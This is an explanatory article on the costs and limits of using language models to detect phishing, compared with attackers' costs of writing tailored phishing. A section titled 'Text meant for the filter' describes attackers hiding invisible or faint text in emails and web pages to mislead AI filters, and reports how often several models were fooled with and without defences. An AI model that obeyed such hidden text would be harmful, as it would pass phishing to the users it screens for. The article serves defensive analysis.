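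Real emails are often longer than the test emails, which would raise these costs, but a provider that runs its own models would pay less than the list price. Microsoft counted 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first quarter of 2026, according to Paubox, an email company. Having Luna read only those would have cost about $1.5 million.

A provider can avoid most of the expense by running cheap checks first. Blocklists cost almost nothing to consult and stop most spam on their own. Mail from a regular correspondent can usually go straight through. The model then has to process only the small share of mail that these checks leave in doubt.

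Which side spends more depends on how much of the mail the defender has Luna read. If an attacker has Luna read 20,000 tokens about each victim and write 1,000, a tailored email costs a quarter of a cent. Heiding and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1% of all email is phishing. At that rate, a defender who has Luna read every email spends 1.8 cents per phishing email, about seven times as much as the attacker. If Luna reads only 1% of the mail, the defender spends about a fourteenth as much as the attacker.

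Halving the price of Luna would halve both sides' costs and leave the ratio unchanged. Defenders gain an advantage by giving the model less text to process, which attackers can't easily do if they want to tailor every message. Attackers may also have to pay for web searches. Google charges $14 per thousand searches beyond a free allowance, so one search about a victim could cost more than five times as much as running the model.

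Model prices don't always fall. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* shows that the price of Gemini 4 Carbon doubled on 1 December 2026, when a promotion ended, and that the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash will double in January. These increases affect defenders more than criminals who run models on stolen keys.

Heiding and colleagues calculated that screening every email with GPT-5 would pay for itself if at least 0.69% of emails were phishing, even at the lowest conversion rate they considered. That threshold seems too low. The calculation appears to assume that recipients click on every phishing email, and it counts savings from stopping phishing that an existing filter would have caught anyway.

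Suppose instead that a firm receives a million emails, of which 10,000 are phishing, and its existing filter stops 99% of those. The remaining 100 cost the firm an average of 50 cents each, or $50 in total. Having Luna read every email would cost $179, more than it could save. Reading only the most doubtful 1% would cost $1.79, and Luna would pay for itself by catching four of the 100. But the cheap checks would have to place those four in the most doubtful 1%.

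### A thousand blocked messages a day

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, flagged 97.25% of the 363 phishing emails that Heiding and colleagues gave it, with no false positives. It caught all 310 that AI models or human experts had written for the study, but missed ten of the 53 ordinary phishing emails, which the researchers had expected to be easy to detect.

Detection depended heavily on the choice of model. GPT-4o caught only 15% of the AI-written emails aimed at real people and wrongly flagged two of the 18 legitimate emails. Models also did much better when the researchers asked whether an email was suspicious than when they asked what it was for.

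Current models should detect more phishing than these did, but the test had too few legitimate emails to show whether they would be safe to use on everyone's mail. A detector that wrongly flags 15% of legitimate emails would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes on the 18 in the test. To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 legitimate emails without an error. Even Virus Bulletin's May 2026 test, with 1,177 legitimate emails, was too small for that.

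A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of a million legitimate messages a day blocks 1,000 of them. If each mistake takes somebody two minutes to find and correct, at $15 an hour, the mistakes cost $500 a day. Luna would cost $179 a day, and a cheaper model would reduce only that part of the bill. Some mistakes also do far more harm than two minutes of lost time, such as a missed job offer or hospital appointment.

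Good filters make false alarms a bigger problem for the detector that runs after them. If only 100 phishing emails are left among a million legitimate ones, and the detector catches 97 of them but also flags 1,000 legitimate messages, more than nine in ten of its alarms are false, and users would soon learn to ignore them.

Restricting the model to doubtful mail also reduces the number of legitimate messages it wrongly flags. If it checks 10,000 legitimate messages a day instead of a million, the same error rate produces ten mistakes instead of 1,000. The true number would probably be higher than ten, because doubtful messages are harder to judge, but even at ten times the error rate the model would wrongly flag only 100.

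Simple rules can cause false positives too. Microsoft (2026) describes a rule that searched emails for invisible characters, which attackers can use to hide instructions to an AI system. The first version kept flagging legitimate messages that contained the flag emojis of England, Scotland or Wales, because those emojis contain the same invisible characters. Microsoft could fix this by adding an exception, but the cause of a language model's mistake is harder to find and fix.

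### Text meant for the filter

Attackers can put text in a phishing message to mislead a model that reads it. This text can be invisible or too faint for a person to notice. Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams* reports that the security company Sublime Security has seen a growing number of phishing emails that use this trick.

The best measurements come from websites rather than emails. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) took 25 real phishing pages that four models had all identified as phishing. They made 225 versions by adding misleading text in different places, and counted how often each model missed the phishing. They then repeated the test with three defences, which were instructions to treat the page only as evidence, a list of well-known brands' real domains, and a check on the format of the model's answer. They also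 ran the defended models on 250 ordinary websites to look for false positives.

| Model | Failures with simple instructions | Failures with defences | Ordinary sites wrongly flagged, with defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.0% | 8.9% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 70.2% | 25.8% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 48.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.1% | 20.4% | 25.2% |

These are 2025 models, and the failures include refusals and answers that software could not use. A filter could treat these as suspicious, so some of the pages would not have got through in practice. Still, simply asking a good model was clearly not a safe way to filter. GPT-5's false positive rate of 1.2% comes from only three websites out of 250, but it is twelve times the 0.1% rate that would already block 1,000 legitimate messages in a million.

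The defences helped Gemma 3, the smallest of the four models, resist the hidden text, partly by making it flag more of everything. Its false positive rate was 6.5% with simple instructions and about four times as high with the defences. An organisation that runs a small free model on its own computer could therefore get more misses and more false alarms than one that pays for a better model.

Microsoft used a rule that detects invisible characters to search emails for hidden instructions to an AI. On 9 February 2026 the rule matched more than 1.3 million emails, up from about 21,000 the day before. The messages offered business loans and contained no such instructions. The attacker had put invisible characters inside words such as "funding" so that a filter looking for those words would not find them.

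The campaign sent up to 2.37 million such messages a day and used the trick heavily for about three months. The trick seems to have helped little, at least against Microsoft. Checks that did not depend on the invisible characters, such as the reputation of the sender and the links, flagged over 99% of the messages. Another Microsoft check reads the words from an image of the message, as a person would see them. The characters also made the campaign easier to detect, because ordinary mail rarely contains them. Microsoft sells this filter, so it has an interest in reporting success. Even 1% of the busiest day's messages would be 23,700.

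### Checks that ignore the wording

Sender authentication costs almost nothing per message, and better writing doesn't help an attacker pass it. Google and Yahoo began requiring it from bulk senders in February 2024. Google defines a bulk sender as one that sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses. Microsoft introduced a similar rule for its consumer email services in May 2025. Google reported that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65%.

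That is a large drop in unauthenticated mail, but fraud may not have fallen as much. Some of the drop must come from honest companies that set up authentication to comply with the rule, and criminals can do the same for domains they own. The rule mainly makes it harder to send mail in somebody else's name and easier for a provider to track how each domain behaves.

Passkeys also protect users without anyone having to judge whether a message is malicious, because there is no password for a fake login page to steal. Setting up a passkey takes some effort once, whereas a filter has to examine every new message. Passkeys should also make it harder for criminals to hijack email accounts and send messages from them, though malware can still get around passkeys by stealing login tokens.

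### Mail from reputable senders

Attackers have responded by sending through services that pass the checks. Răileanu and Luca report that in Virus Bulletin's September 2026 test, the fake German payment reminder that got past many filters came through Amazon's bulk email service. The fake Romanian bank notice passed authentication for a domain unrelated to the bank. Authentication worked correctly in both cases, but it confirmed only which domain sent the message, not that the domain belonged to an honest sender or to the company named in the text.

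The loan campaign that Microsoft tracked sent its mail through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing platform. To count clicks, the platform replaces links in its customers' emails with links to its own domains, which made the campaign's links look respectable too. In two weeks that Microsoft examined, about 92% of the campaign's mail came from one block of 256 internet addresses. A provider could have stopped nearly all of that mail by blocking those addresses, but this would also have blocked mail from the platform's honest customers.

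This moves part of the job to the sending service, which can see who opened the account, how they paid and what else they have sent. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that invisible characters do not change the results of its content checks, and that it treats heavy use of them as suspicious. The campaign still continued for months. A stricter service could limit how much new customers send until they have a good record, but this would also delay small businesses with genuine newsletters.

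The attacker still had to reuse many things. On the first day, the campaign used 148 finance-themed domains, and the twenty busiest had names made from only 28 words, such as "capital", "boost" and "funding". A language model could easily invent more varied names. But the attacker would also need different sending accounts, links and timing to keep a large provider from connecting the messages, and some of those cost more than generating text.

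### Who gets the protection

Rao and Reiley linked the concentration of email in a few large providers to economies of scale, which any fixed cost can illustrate. A security team that costs $3 million a year adds 0.3 cents per user at a provider with a billion users, while the same team would cost a firm with 50 employees $60,000 per employee.

Language models reduce this advantage in one respect, because providers charge for them by the token. The small firm in the first table could have Luna read all its mail for $330 a year, a job it could never have afforded to give a person. But somebody has to connect the model to the mail server, protect it against hidden text and handle false positives, and that work is much the same for 50 users as for 50,000.

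User reports also help large providers more than small ones. Suppose one recipient in 100 reports a phishing email, and a filter blocks the message after ten reports. About 1,000 people receive it before the block. If the campaign targets a million users of one provider, the block protects the other 99.9%. A school with 200 staff would get about two reports even if everyone received the message, so its filter would never block it.

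The school can share this protection by buying a commercial filter or moving its mail to a large provider. Many small organisations have good reason to do so, since the free version of Rspamd, which they could run themselves, missed about a third of spam in Virus Bulletin's June 2026 test. But they then give an outside company access to their mail and depend on its decisions. Attackers can also benefit when many people rely on one large provider's filter, because a message that gets past it may reach many of them before the provider reacts.

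Access to the strongest models may be just as uneven. Google Cloud lists "Cyber" versions of its Gemini 4 models, and Gemini 4 Carbon Cyber Permissive costs the same per token as the ordinary version. A small firm could afford to use it to some extent, but would need staff who know what to do with the results, and approval if access is restricted.

Heiding and colleagues expect attackers to have an advantage for a while, because they can use a new model immediately, while defenders first need infrastructure, new policies and users' trust. This delay is a bigger problem for an individual firm than for a large mail provider, which can test a new check on part of its traffic and then switch it on for everyone.

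Defenders can still stop an attack after an email gets past their filter, although people often say that an attacker has to succeed only once. If a filter stops 99.9% of tailored emails, an attacker who sends 1,000 to one company has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through, assuming each has the same independent chance. But the first few hundred failures should alert the company. The email that gets through also has to fool its reader, and the bank or a second login check may still stop the fraud.

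The defender's advantage is weakest when a criminal sends a small firm one well-researched email from a supplier's real account. Even then, the firm can phone the supplier on a number it already has before changing any bank details. This check works however well the email is written, and 20 five-minute calls a year would take the firm less than two hours.
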